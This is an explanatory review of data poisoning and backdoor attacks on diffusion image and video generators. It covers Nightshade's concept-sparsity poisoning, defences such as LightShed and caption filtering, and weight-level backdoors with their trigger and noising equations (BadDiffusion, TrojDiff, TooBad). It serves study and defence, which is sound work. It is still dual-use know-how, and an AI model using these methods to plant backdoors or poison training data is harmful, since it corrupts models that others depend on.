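# Data poisoning and backdoors in image, video and other generative models

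## What poisoning and backdoors are, and how image generators learn

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Poisoned data can plant a backdoor, but it can also spoil a model's output for everyone who uses it. Someone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can also plant a backdoor without touching any data. Researchers have documented both kinds of attack extensively in models that write text. How far the findings apply to models that generate images, video, speech, music and 3D scenes is less settled, and depends a good deal on how those models learn.

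### Triggers, targets and success rates

In an invented example of a backdoor, someone publishes a few hundred web pages in which the made-up word "velquist" always appears next to praise for one brand of phone. A company scrapes those pages along with billions of others and trains a chatbot on them all. The chatbot then gives balanced answers about phones unless the question contains "velquist", in which case it praises the brand. The word is the trigger, and the praise is the target, the output the attacker wants the trigger to produce. A few hundred pages is plausible, since about 250 documents can be enough to backdoor text models of quite different sizes. In other kinds of model, the trigger may be a single character, a pattern in an image, a pattern of noise or a sequence of actions.

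According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. However, someone other than the attacker can supply the trigger. If the trigger is a phrase that ordinary people type, those people will activate the backdoor themselves.

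Poisoning can also work without a backdoor. In *Nightshade*, the standard image example, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) paired captions about dogs with pictures of cats and added the pairs to the training data of a text-to-image model. With enough of these pairs, the model produces a cat for every user who enters a prompt such as "a dog running in snow".

Those pairs are dirty-label poison, meaning that anyone who sees the image and caption together can tell they do not match. In clean-label poison, the two appear to match. Shan and colleagues also built clean-label poison, using small pixel changes that shift how a model represents an image while a person still sees the original subject. The term "clean-label" comes from image classification, where Vassilev and colleagues define it as poisoning in which the attacker has no control over the labels. Image generators train on free-form captions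 instead of class labels, so for them the test is whether the caption and image appear to match. A filter that compares the two will catch much dirty-label poison but may miss clean-label poison.

Papers report the amount of poison either as an absolute count of poisoned examples or as a poisoning rate, which is their share of the training set. The same attack can look much larger or smaller depending on the measure. For example, a thousand mislabelled dog pictures in LAION-Aesthetic, a public set of 600 million captioned images, give a poisoning rate of under 0.0002%. But Shan and colleagues put the share of images associated with the word "dog" at about 0.1%, or some 600,000, and the poison makes up nearly 0.2% of those, a thousand times its share of the whole set.

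The attack success rate is the share of test outputs that show the attacker's intended result. Searching for a fixed phrase is sometimes enough to check a text model's output, but a person or another model has to judge images and video. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BadVideo*, put backdoors into two video generators and had both a multimodal language model and human volunteers judge the results. For one type of target, the language model found the target in 84.3% of the first generator's videos, and the volunteers found it in 92.3% of a sample. For the second generator, the figures were 80.5% and 79.5%. A gap of several points between two papers may therefore come from the judge. The success rate also doesn't measure whether the model otherwise works as expected, which an attacker needs too. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark of nine attacks, separately score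 whether the output still matches the rest of the prompt and whether the model still performs well on prompts without the trigger.

### How a text-to-image diffusion model learns

Most published attacks on image generators target diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise step by step, which lets it turn random noise into an image or video. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) describes the usual design, which has three parts: a text encoder that turns the prompt into vectors, a denoising network guided by those vectors, and an autoencoder that converts between pixels and a compressed form of the image.

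Training starts with a very large number of captioned images. Microsoft's *Lens* (2026), a fairly small current model, learned from 800 million. Its developers discarded blurry, watermarked, pornographic and duplicate images, among others, and used a separate model, GPT-4.1, to write a new caption of about 109 words for each remaining image.

The autoencoder then compresses each image into a smaller set of numbers called a latent. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this step because most of the bits in a photograph record detail that nobody perceives, and training a network on all of it wastes computation. In the autoencoders that *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) compares, each side of the image shrinks eightfold and each remaining position holds 16 numbers, so an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels goes from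 about 3.1 million numbers to about 262,000.

Next comes the noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, defined a schedule of 1,000 steps along which an image gradually dissolves. Training does not have to walk through them in order, because a single formula gives the noisy version at any step:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

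Here $z_0$ is the clean latent, $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise of the same size, $t$ is the step, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ rises. So $z_t$ is nearly identical to $z_0$ at early steps and nearly pure noise by the end.

The network has to work out which noise went in. Its training loss, in the form that Rombach and colleagues gave for text-conditioned models, is

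$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\left\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\, t,\, \tau_\theta(y)\big) \right\|_2^2\right]$$

The caption is $y$, and $\tau_\theta(y)$ is the set of vectors that the text encoder makes from it. The denoising network $\epsilon_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, takes the noisy latent, the step and the text vectors, and estimates the noise. The double bars with the small 2s mean the squared distance between the true noise and the estimate. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training images with their captions, random noise and random steps. Training adjusts the weights to make that average small.

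This formula does not depend on whether a caption is true, so false captions can poison the model. Since $z_t$ is known, predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean picture. When a picture of a cat has a caption describing a dog, the network lowers its loss by learning to predict a cat from the word "dog". If real dogs and mislabelled cats share the word, the prediction that minimises squared error is an average of the two, weighted by how common each is and how well each fits the noisy latent. At high noise levels little of the picture is visible, so the prediction depends mostly on the caption and the proportion of poisoned examples among those that share it. A rare trigger word makes the attack easier because few honest examples contain it, so a small number of poisoned ones can make up a large share.

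Newer models such as *Lens* and Qwen-Image train by flow matching, which mixes the clean latent $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line, $x_\sigma = (1-\sigma)x_0 + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\sigma$ runs from 0 for the clean image to 1 for pure noise. The network learns to predict the direction from image to noise, $\epsilon - x_0$ (some papers reverse the sign). Given the noisy latent and $\sigma$, this direction determines the clean latent, so a false caption distorts what the network learns in the same way as in older models.

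The text vectors reach the picture through cross-attention, the layers through which words in the prompt influence regions of the image:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The network computes the queries $Q$ from the positions of the noisy latent, and the keys $K$ and values $V$ from the text vectors; $d$ is the length of each query and key. It compares each position's query with every word's key, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. Each position then receives the weighted average of the values. A trigger word meant to replace the whole scene must affect most positions, while one that adds a logo in a corner needs to affect only a few. In 2021 these layers were part of a convolutional network called a U-Net. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, describes how transformers have since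 replaced it in many models. *Lens* passes text and image features together through 48 transformer blocks, with separate branches for text and image.

The system makes a picture by running the process backwards. It starts with a latent of pure random noise, then repeatedly uses the network to estimate the noise and removes part of it. The autoencoder then decodes the final latent into pixels. The sampler of Ho and colleagues took 1,000 of these denoising steps. *Lens* takes 20, and a faster variant takes four.

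### Where an attacker could enter

Each stage of this process depends on material from elsewhere, starting with the images. Shan and colleagues said the web-scraped datasets of 2023, which held 500 million to five billion images, were minimally moderated. Today's developers filter far more, but mostly for quality. The nine filters in *Lens* cover things like resolution, sharpness, nudity and duplicates, and none checks for deliberate tampering.

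Attackers can also poison captions, though current practice has made this harder. If an attacker uploads a cat picture with a caption about dogs, the *Lens* pipeline should replace it with a caption about cats, which would defeat this simple dirty-label attack. A clean-label image that also misleads the captioning model might still get through. The Qwen team, however, kept some web captions because they contain names of plants and cartoon characters that machine-written captions often lack, and used two filters to remove pairs in which the text and image disagree.

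Later in training, developers use human preferences to adjust the model. For Qwen-Image, annotators marked the best and worst of several generated pictures for each of many prompts, and the developers trained the model to produce pictures more like the preferred ones. An annotator with an agenda could in principle favour pictures that contain some feature, or do so only when the prompt contains a certain word.

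An attacker is more likely to succeed when poisoning data for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, because each poisoned example makes up a larger share of the training data. Fine-tuning is also common among companies, which adapt public models to their own products, and hobbyists, who adapt them to produce a particular character or style. Both often use data that other people collected.

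An image generator can also inherit tampering from a pretrained component. The text encoder in *Lens* is GPT-OSS, an existing language model whose weights the developers kept frozen. Poisoned images cannot corrupt a frozen encoder, but a developer who uses a tampered copy inherits whatever is in it, and inspecting the image data would not reveal the tampering. The attacker in *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) works this way, with access to one or more text encoders and nothing else in the system.

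Add-on modules are small sets of extra weights that users load on top of a model they already have. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* trains a small add-on for the text encoder alone, so that a short prompt has the effect of a longer, rewritten one, and leaves the rest of the generator unchanged. An attacker could use the same kind of module to change what a generator produces from a prompt.

Finally, an attacker can tamper with a finished model. In *Trigger without Trace* (2025), the attacker alters a model's parameters and releases the result on a third-party platform for others to download. Changing the parameters does not always require training. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) describes an earlier method, EvilEdit, that edits a backdoor directly into the weights without using any data.

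### Three levels of access

These ways in call for very different attackers, and three levels of access cover nearly all of the published work.

Data-only access means the attacker contributes training examples and controls nothing else. In *Nightshade*, the attacker can post images with any captions and experiment on their own copy of an open model, but does not control the victim's training. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) makes a similar assumption about datasets shared for fine-tuning, and aims to make the model add a company's logo to its images without a trigger in the prompt.

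Fine-tuning access means the attacker runs the training, or a late stage of it. Wang and colleagues imagine a customer who downloads a video model, has an outside firm fine-tune it because that takes a lot of computation, and checks only the quality of the result. The firm can choose both the data and the training settings.

With weight access, the attacker edits the parameters directly or publishes a modified model, encoder or add-on under a plausible name.

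The word "poisoning" in a paper's title doesn't show what level of access the attacker needs. Shan and colleagues objected in 2023 that earlier backdoor attacks on diffusion models used poisoned data but also assumed the attacker could change the denoising steps or the training loss, which no one can do by uploading pictures. *Gungnir* (2025) likewise assumes the attacker can both poison some of the data and manipulate the training process. Such results belong under fine-tuning access or above.

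More access makes an attack more reliable but doesn't necessarily let it affect more people. An attacker who has the model's weights can test a backdoor before release, but harms only the people who choose that copy. An attacker who posts poisoned images can rarely tell whether any developer has collected them, but if one has, the effect could end up in a model with millions of users. Most studies assume a single attacker and a model that doesn't change after release. *Awakening the Hydra* criticises this simplification because many people modify and share open models, and one person's backdoor may interfere with another's.

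### What differs from text

A text model picks each token from a fixed vocabulary, so its output either contains a given word or does not. An image is a grid of continuous values, so an attacker's target can be present to any degree. Lin and colleagues sort the targets in the literature into four types: a fixed picture that replaces the whole output, a patch (which the attacker may blend in faintly), a swapped object, and a changed style. They propose an added object as a fifth. Searching for a forbidden string has no close equivalent for a slight shift in style, so detecting the attack and measuring its success both depend on thresholds.

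Prompts also leave most of a picture unspecified. A request for a woman who sits and talks to the camera doesn't describe the wall behind her or, in a video, how that wall changes. Wang and colleagues' attack exploits this gap by having the model generate the woman as requested and put the target in the background. A user who compares the result with the prompt finds no contradiction. Current systems narrow the gap a little. *Lens* uses a language model to expand vague requests into detailed prompts before the generator receives them, and this step might happen to delete an odd-looking trigger word. But even a hundred-word prompt specifies only a small part of an image.

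The third difference is the number of inputs. A text-only chatbot has one, while a diffusion model has at least two, the prompt and the starting noise. Lin and colleagues treat triggers in each as separate families of attack. The noise is harder to reach from outside, since a person who types a prompt into a website does not normally choose it. Image editors also take a picture as input. In Qwen-Image, the user's picture enters twice, once through the language model that interprets the request and once as a latent beside the noise. *Gungnir* uses the artistic style of an input picture as its trigger, so there is no suspicious word or patch to find. World models, which predict how a scene will develop, often take a stream of actions as well.

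Whether the dangers known from text models extend to these systems therefore depends on three questions. The first is whether an attacker can implant the behaviour at all, which attack success rates measure. The second is what access the attacker needs. This depends on the assumptions in each paper's threat model, which people often leave out when they repeat the headline number. The third is whether such an attack reaches systems that people use. A 90% success rate on a laboratory copy of an open model is almost no evidence of that. The relevant evidence is what developers collect and filter, where users get their models, and whether anyone has found a poisoned model in circulation.

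## Poisoning what a model draws for an ordinary word

Nightshade, which can make a model draw cats when asked for dogs, needs no trigger and remains the best-known attack on image generators. A group at the University of Chicago posted the paper in October 2023 and presented it at a security conference in 2024. The models it targeted are now several generations old (the newest was Stable Diffusion XL, or SDXL, from mid-2023), but most later work on poisoned images still starts from Nightshade.

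Unusually for an attack, it was meant to help artists. The group, led by the computer scientist Ben Zhao, wanted to help those whose work AI companies had scraped without asking. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* describes a public discussion at which Zhao suggested a tool that would turn art into digital junk once someone scraped it. The artist Karla Ortiz, who soon afterwards sued several AI companies, wanted something more fun, so that if anyone put her name in a prompt, "bananas would come out".

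### Few pictures for each word

Shan and colleagues noted that earlier attacks on other kinds of model typically needed poisoned data to make up close to 20% of the training set. At that rate, poisoning a model trained on LAION-Aesthetic would take around 120 million images, which seems impractical.

But poisoned images compete only with the training images that share their word, and most words have few, a property Shan and colleagues call concept sparsity. In LAION-Aesthetic, they found that over 92% of concepts each appear in under 0.04% of captions, or fewer than 240,000 images. Captions can also refer to a concept without naming it ("puppy" for "dog"), so they also counted by meaning. By that count, over 92% of concepts were each linked to less than 0.2% of the images.

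### Mislabelled pictures

The simple version of the attack uses dirty-label poison. Shan and colleagues tried it on 121 concepts, both everyday objects and art styles. They trained one diffusion model from scratch on a million captioned images, and further trained three existing models (Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd) on a smaller set that included the poison. They evaluated the results using human raters and CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text.

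In the model trained from scratch, the attack succeeded 82% of the time as judged by people, and 77% as judged by CLIP, with 500 poisoned samples per concept. With 1,000 samples, the rates rose to 98% and 92%. The training set had an average of 2,260 clean images related to each concept, so 500 poisoned samples made up about 18% of the images for that concept, and 1,000 made up about 31%. Older attacks needed a similar share, 20%, so the dirty-label attack is no more efficient than they were. It looks small only when the 500 images are measured against the full training set of a million, of which they are 0.05%.

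Against the existing models, 750 poisoned samples achieved about 85% success and 1,000 achieved more than 90%, even though these models had already learned each concept from nearly a million clean images on average, which should have made them harder to poison. This is probably because further training doesn't reuse the old images, which affect the model only through what its weights retain. If an update of 100,000 images resembles LAION-Aesthetic, it contains fewer than 200 clean images of a typical concept, so 750 poisoned ones outnumber them almost four to one.

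### Hiding the mismatch in the pixels

Nightshade proper is the optimised, clean-label version, which also needs fewer samples.

Nightshade is effective partly because its captions and images are consistent. It uses captions that are clearly about the target concept. Captions in a web dataset often mention several things, so a caption about a couple walking a dog past a cathedral spreads its influence over all of them. For the images, Shan and colleagues push the model toward prototypes made by an image generator. A generator prompted for a plain photo of a cat returns a typical one each time, so the images' effects on the model add up. Real photographs of cats differ in breed, pose and background, so their effects partly cancel.

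The prototypes themselves never enter the training data. Nightshade takes an ordinary photograph of a dog and changes its pixels slightly, so that a model's image encoder represents it much as it would represent the prototype cat:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \text{Dist}\big(F(x+\delta),\,F(x_a)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|<p$$

Here $x$ is the dog photograph, $x_a$ is the prototype cat, and $F$ is the feature extractor, which turns an image into the numbers a generator trains on. The perturbation $\delta$ is the change to the pixels, and $p$ limits how visible that change can be.

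The denoising network works on latents, so a dog photograph with nearly the latent of a cat is almost the same to it as a cat picture captioned "dog". *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) classes Nightshade as an encoder attack for this reason. The other main family of attacks uses no target picture and perturbs images to maximize the denoising loss.

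With about 50 samples per concept, Nightshade succeeded 70 to 80% of the time. On SDXL, 100 samples gave 85% and 200 gave 96%, as judged by CLIP. Shan and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data about the target. The poison needed rose with it, and averaged about 2% of the related clean images. For a concept with the average 2,260, that is

$$0.02 \times 2{,}260 \approx 45$$

images, about a eleventh of the 500 in the dirty-label test. So the optimisation brought a real gain on top of concept sparsity. The 2% is a share of the clean images in the current training run, though, and the same ratio applied to a concept with a million clean images would call for about 20,000 poisoned ones.

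### Related words, other models and later training

Poisoning one word also affects related words, because a text encoder gives them similar vectors. A model that has learned to draw cats for "dog" tends to go wrong on "puppy" and "wolf" too. In the SDXL test with 100 poison samples, the target concept went wrong 85% of the time, compared with 76% for the words closest to it in meaning, 69% for the next closest group, 22% for words further off and 5% for everything else. Tripling the number of samples raised the 22% to 55% but barely changed the figure for unrelated words. The damage also spreads to associated concepts that aren't synonyms. After Shan and colleagues poisoned "fantasy art", prompts for a dragon or for a painting by the fantasy illustrator Michael Whelan also came out wrong.

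An artist doesn't know which model will be trained on a picture, so the perturbation has to work on encoders it was not made for. When Shan and colleagues built the poison with one of their four models and trained another on it, the success rate dropped somewhat but stayed above 70% with 200 samples. Part of that test was fairly easy, because Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL use autoencoders of the same architecture (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*). DeepFloyd, which denoises pixels directly, differs more from both.

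The poison also lasted, with a success rate still above 80% after training on a further 200,000 clean images. Concept sparsity helps to explain this, since most of those images were unrelated to the poisoned concept and did little to help the model relearn it.

### Damaging the whole model

For the paper's most alarming result, Shan and colleagues poisoned SDXL on up to 500 concepts at once, with 100 samples for each, and then measured how it handled prompts in general. The CLIP score measures how well pictures match their prompts, and higher is better. FID compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and lower is better. The last column below compares the poison with an update of 100,000 clean images.

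| Model | Poisoned images | CLIP score | FID | Poison as share of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean SDXL | 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 | 0% |
| 100 concepts poisoned | 10,000 | 0.27 | 28.5 | 9% |
| 250 concepts poisoned | 25,000 | 0.24 | 39.6 | 20% |
| 500 concepts poisoned | 50,000 | 0.21 | 47.4 | 33% |
| AttnGAN, a much older generator | n/a | 0.26 | 35.5 | n/a |
| Random noise | n/a | 0.20 | 49.4 | n/a |

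With 250 concepts poisoned, the model did worse than AttnGAN, a system from before diffusion models became dominant, and with 500 it was barely better than noise. But this took a lot of poison. The 25,000 images for 250 concepts are a fifth of the combined training set, the same 20% that the paper says older attacks usually need. An appendix gives the number of clean images in the update as 50,000 instead of 100,000, which would make the share a third. "A small number of samples" fairly describes what Nightshade needs to poison one concept, but not what it needs to cause general collapse, and news coverage and social media posts have often confused the two.

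Most of the prompts that failed in the collapse were never targets. To explain this, Ding and colleagues, from the same Chicago group, treat the cross-attention layers as solving a matching problem between a graph of text concepts and a graph of visual features, with the training pairs as the known matches. A single attack gives the model one wrong match, which it can learn as an exception. Many attacks at once give it matches that contradict the structure of both graphs. For example, "bird" is matched to chandeliers and "fish" to bicycles, while words close to each are matched to different images. Ding and colleagues measure how hard the matching is with a quantity called Alignment Difficulty, and prove that it grows with the number of poisoned concepts. They conjecture that past some point no practical model can fit the data, so the model produces something like a weighted average of unrelated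 pictures, which doesn't depict anything. They call this result implosion.

Their experiments support this both for models trained from scratch and for updated ones. Clean-label poison had to cover more concepts than dirty-label poison to do the same damage. Ordinary defences neither stopped an implosion nor repaired one efficiently. The practical remedy was to go back to a copy of the model saved before the attack, which a company can do if it keeps checkpoints. *Awakening the Hydra*, a later paper from another group, treats implosion as an instability that hinders an attacker who wants many backdoors in one model but needs it to keep drawing well.

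### Filters, and LightShed

Shan and colleagues tested several defences and found none adequate. One compares each caption with its image and discards poor matches. At a setting that wrongly discarded 10% of clean images, it caught 91% of the dirty-label poison but only 47% of Nightshade's, leaving enough for the attack to work. At that rate, it would also remove 60 million clean images from LAION-Aesthetic. Filtering out images with unusually high training loss had a similar weakness, because the web contains many clean images that are unusual enough to have a high loss.

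They also tried replacing every caption with a machine-written one, as the *Lens* developers now do. Against Nightshade this cut the success rate by less than six points, because the captioning model looks at a picture of a dog and correctly writes "dog", which is what the attacker wanted. (A captioning model that someone had tampered with would be a separate problem.)

These were all general-purpose filters, and none had learned what Nightshade's own perturbations look like. Anyone can download Nightshade and run it on clean images to get matched pairs, with and without the perturbation, and *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) trains on such examples. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) describes LightShed as an autoencoder that learns to suppress a picture's content and reconstruct only the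 perturbation. LightShed measures the randomness of the reconstruction to decide whether the picture is protected. If it is, LightShed subtracts the reconstruction and returns a cleaned image.

LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and raised no false alarms on clean ones. The lack of false alarms matters as much as the detection rate, because poison is rare in a real dataset and even a modest false alarm rate would discard far more clean images than poisoned ones. Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed also successfully removes the perturbations, and that one model can recognise those made by several tools.

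Martin and colleagues independently tested LightShed, unchanged, on their own pictures. It flagged 93.8% of the Nightshade images, 50% of those treated with Glaze (the same laboratory's tool against style copying), and all of those treated with both. These figures are rough because the main image set had only nine originals, but they suggest that LightShed performs somewhat worse on unfamiliar pictures than in its original tests. Artists who apply both tools for extra safety should note that the combination was the easiest to detect. The perturbations are quite regular. They follow the structure of the underlying picture, and a small set of channels in LightShed's middle layers responds to them consistently across styles. This may be because an attack that has to shift features in a particular direction without visible damage doesn't have much room to look random.

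### A deterrent for artists

Nightshade's makers presented it as a deterrent and never promised that it would be impossible to remove. Companies can ignore artists' opt-out lists and instructions to web crawlers without penalty, and poisoned images add one. In The Markup's *Meet Nightshade a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI* (2023), Shawn Shan, the Nightshade paper's lead author, said the tool might give companies and artists an incentive to work together. Shan also confirmed that it affects only pictures scraped after the artist has treated and posted them, not those already collected.

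On this view, LightShed is less of a defeat than it looks, since cleaning images is extra work. Shan and colleagues argued that any detector would have to be very fast to be practical for hundreds of millions of images, but that argument has weakened since 2023. At one second per image, 600 million images would take a single processor 19 years but a thousand processors only a week, and Microsoft has since run a far heavier model over an even larger set to write captions. Shan and colleagues also argued that even a perfect detector would serve artists, because a company that found poisoned images would leave them out. That holds if the company only detects the poison, but if it also removes the perturbation, it can use the art, and LightShed shows that removal is feasible.

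Poisoning can still deter developers who don't clean their training data, but nobody has measured how many developers that is. Artists have taken to the idea, and a statement from the University of Cambridge, where Foerster works, put the combined downloads of Nightshade and Glaze at almost nine million by mid-2025. It also warned that artists who rely on the tools are still at risk. LightShed's makers say they want to prompt better protection, and their project page offers the code only to researchers, on request. But the method is public, and a company with a machine-learning team could rebuild it.

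### How Glaze differs

Glaze, an earlier tool from the same laboratory, addresses a different threat. Someone can imitate a living illustrator by fine-tuning an existing model on a few of the illustrator's pictures. Glaze perturbs the pictures so that their features resemble those of another style, and the fine-tuned model learns the wrong style. Glaze doesn't change the subject, so a model fine-tuned on glazed portraits still learns about portraits.

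Nightshade images compete with every clean picture of the same concept, so their number and share of the training data matter a great deal. Glaze mostly avoids this problem because the imitator trains on the artist's own work, and if the artist has glazed all of it, the poisoning rate is 100%. Nightshade also affects more people when it succeeds, because it corrupts what the model draws for a word for everyone who uses the model, including people who have never copied anyone, while Glaze protects one person's style from one imitator.

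The imitator has a large advantage over the artist because the imitator goes second. Martin and colleagues describe a cleaning method that adds noise to the picture and then runs an upscaling program that removes the noise. In some cases, people could not reliably tell the cleaned pictures from the unprotected originals. Drawings with flat colours and little texture were the easiest to clean. Styborski and colleagues compressed the images as JPEGs, trained only at the noisier steps, where the perturbations have least effect, and restricted learning to the region that contains the subject, all without a cleaning model. Against six poisons meant to stop a model from learning a new subject, the results matched those of training on clean images.

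Protection also varies a lot between pictures, which averages hide. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, applied six protection methods of this type, though not Glaze itself, to 300 artworks and trained a model to imitate each one. They set a pass mark at the point where raters thought about half the imitations had failed. With one fixed setting for every picture, 18% of the artworks fell below the mark on one measure of style, as did 48% of the hardest quarter. Pictures that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others. Choosing the method and strength separately for each picture reduced failures to 4%, but when the imitator cleaned the images aggressively first, few artworks passed with any method.

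### Tests on newer models

No group outside Chicago seems to have published a test of what a 2025 or 2026 image generator draws after training on Nightshade images. The independent work covers detection, removal and theory. Even recent studies of image protection use old models. Kang and colleagues (November 2026) used Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL, and *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (October 2026) starts every experiment from Stable Diffusion 2.1. These models are small and open, so a university can afford to retrain them hundreds of times. Only the large developers can do that with a current flagship model.

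*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) is the closest thing to an update, though it poisons a later stage of training, in which developers refine a model using human preferences. Its attacker used two newer generators, Flux.1 and Z-Image-Turbo, to make pictures with hidden feature changes, and mixed them into pairs for annotators to compare. In a blind test, the annotators preferred the altered picture to a deliberately worse one in about 92% of pairs, so the attacker didn't need to falsify the labels. This shows that hiding one picture's features inside another still fools people when the pictures come from newer generators. It doesn't show whether a newer generator would learn the wrong thing from Nightshade's own images.

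There are two reasons to expect the released version of Nightshade to work less well on newer models. It optimises its perturbation against the encoders in use when it was made, and models such as Qwen-Image use autoencoders that keep several times as many numbers for each position in the latent. Captions of a hundred words also link a picture to many concepts, which probably dilutes the effect on each. Neither change removes the underlying weakness, because training still teaches a model to link a caption to whatever latent comes with it, and most words are still rare. An attacker could redo the optimisation against a newer encoder if its weights were public.

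## Backdoors planted by someone who trains or edits the model

Most research on backdoors in image generators assumes an attacker who trains the model or has its weights, whereas an artist who uses Nightshade can only post pictures. An attacker with this access can put the trigger in the starting noise or in the prompt, and can alter the text encoder, the denoising network or both. These choices largely determine who could activate the backdoor.

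### Triggers in the starting noise

The first attacks on diffusion models themselves, from late 2022 and 2023, hid the trigger in the random noise from which generation starts. They mainly targeted small models that take no prompt and turn noise into an image, such as a random face. In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022), Chou, Chen and Ho introduced the BadDiffusion attack. One of their models generated normal faces from ordinary noise, but generated one particular cat when an image of eyeglasses was added to the noise.

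BadDiffusion works by changing the noising process that the network learns to reverse. Normal training uses the usual formula for a noisy image, with $x$ in place of $z$ because these models work directly on pixels:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

For poisoned examples, the attacker uses

$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x'_0 + \left(1-\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\right) r + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

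Here $x'_0$ is the target picture and $r$ is a training image with the trigger stamped on it. As $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls towards 0, the target fades out and $r$ fades in. The normal process ends in noise centred on zero, while the altered one ends in equally strong noise centred on $r$. The network learns to reverse both, so it turns plain noise into a face and marked noise into the cat. The attacker also changes the training loss so that, on poisoned examples, the network has to predict the noise plus a multiple of $r$. An ordinary sampler then removes the trigger along with the noise.

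Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, altered the process a little differently:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\big(\gamma\epsilon + (1-\gamma)\delta\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the trigger, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the noise remains. The process ends in a blend of trigger and noise, such as a faint Hello Kitty in static. According to *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, TrojDiff also needs a separate schedule for adding the trigger at each step, whereas BadDiffusion reuses the noise schedule.

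TrojDiff can target a single picture, a class of pictures the model was already trained on, or a new class. On a set of celebrity faces, its success rate reached 96.9% for an existing class. For a new class, the rate always exceeded 98%, and the quality of ordinary output hardly fell. But the attacker has to control the noise and also run a special sampler that subtracts the trigger at every step.

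BadDiffusion needs a fairly high poisoning rate. Its results suggest 10%, although Chou and colleagues concluded that 5% was enough in most of their settings. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel images, the similarity between the triggered output and the target (1 means identical) ranged from 0.27 to 0.65 at a 5% poisoning rate and was above 0.9 in every setting at 10%. Ordinary images did not get worse. Their FID (lower is better) was between 7 and 11 at 10%, compared with 14.8 for the model the attack started from.

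BadDiffusion's backdoor largely disappeared when Chou and colleagues switched to the faster samplers that most people use. *VillanDiffusion* (2023) fixed this with a more general version of the attack. In a comparison on four fast samplers, the similarity of BadDiffusion's outputs to the target stayed below 0.07, while VillanDiffusion's reached at least 0.97 with about the same ordinary image quality.

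All of these attacks fit one equation, which Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, write as

$$\hat{x}_t = a(t)\,\hat{x}_0 + b(t)\,\epsilon + c(t)\,\delta$$

In this form, $a$, $b$ and $c$ set how much of the target, the noise and the trigger is present at each step, and normal training has $c(t) = 0$. Earlier attackers had mostly picked the trigger $\delta$ arbitrarily. Truong and Le noticed that a model learned some triggers faster than others, so they searched for a faint change to the noise that already pushes a clean model's output towards the target. Backdoor training then has to change the model less. On CIFAR-10, their method succeeded over 85% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, where earlier work typically needed 10%. At 5%, it reached nearly 100% after three to five passes through the data.

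TooBad's attacker still runs the fine-tuning, with an altered noising process, and can use as much poison as they like, so the low poisoning rate matters less than it seems. A better trigger saves this attacker computing time and may leave fewer traces, but it doesn't let an outsider mount the attack by uploading pictures.

### Who controls the noise

*TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) argues that attacks that put a trigger in the starting noise "have little practical value" because an attacker cannot reach that noise on a victim's machine. This is probably right for ordinary image generation. On a website, the service draws the noise, and on a home computer the user's own software does. An attacker who runs a private copy of the model can add any pattern to the noise, but then nobody else sees the result.

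Many programs do let people choose a seed, the number that determines which random noise the computer draws. This only selects among ordinary noise patterns, though. The standard BadDiffusion trigger on CIFAR-10 covers a patch of 14 by 14 pixels, or 588 numbers across three colours. If it moved each of them by half a standard deviation, the total shift along that pattern would be

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{588} \approx 12$$

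standard deviations, which nobody will find by trying seeds. Aiken and colleagues describe an earlier method, DevilDiffusion, that relies instead on uncommon seeds whose noise happens to contain the pattern. The attacker then has to wait for one to come up.

Inpainting, in which a model repairs or fills in part of an existing picture, is a more realistic setting for an attack because the picture can come from anyone. Chou and colleagues damaged CIFAR-10 images in three ways and had a backdoored model restore them. The model repaired images without the trigger and produced the attacker's target image when the trigger was present. A victim could activate such a backdoor by editing a photograph from the internet that contains the trigger. The test shows that this kind of attack is possible, but it is weak evidence about current image editors because it used tiny images and a model that doesn't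 take prompts.

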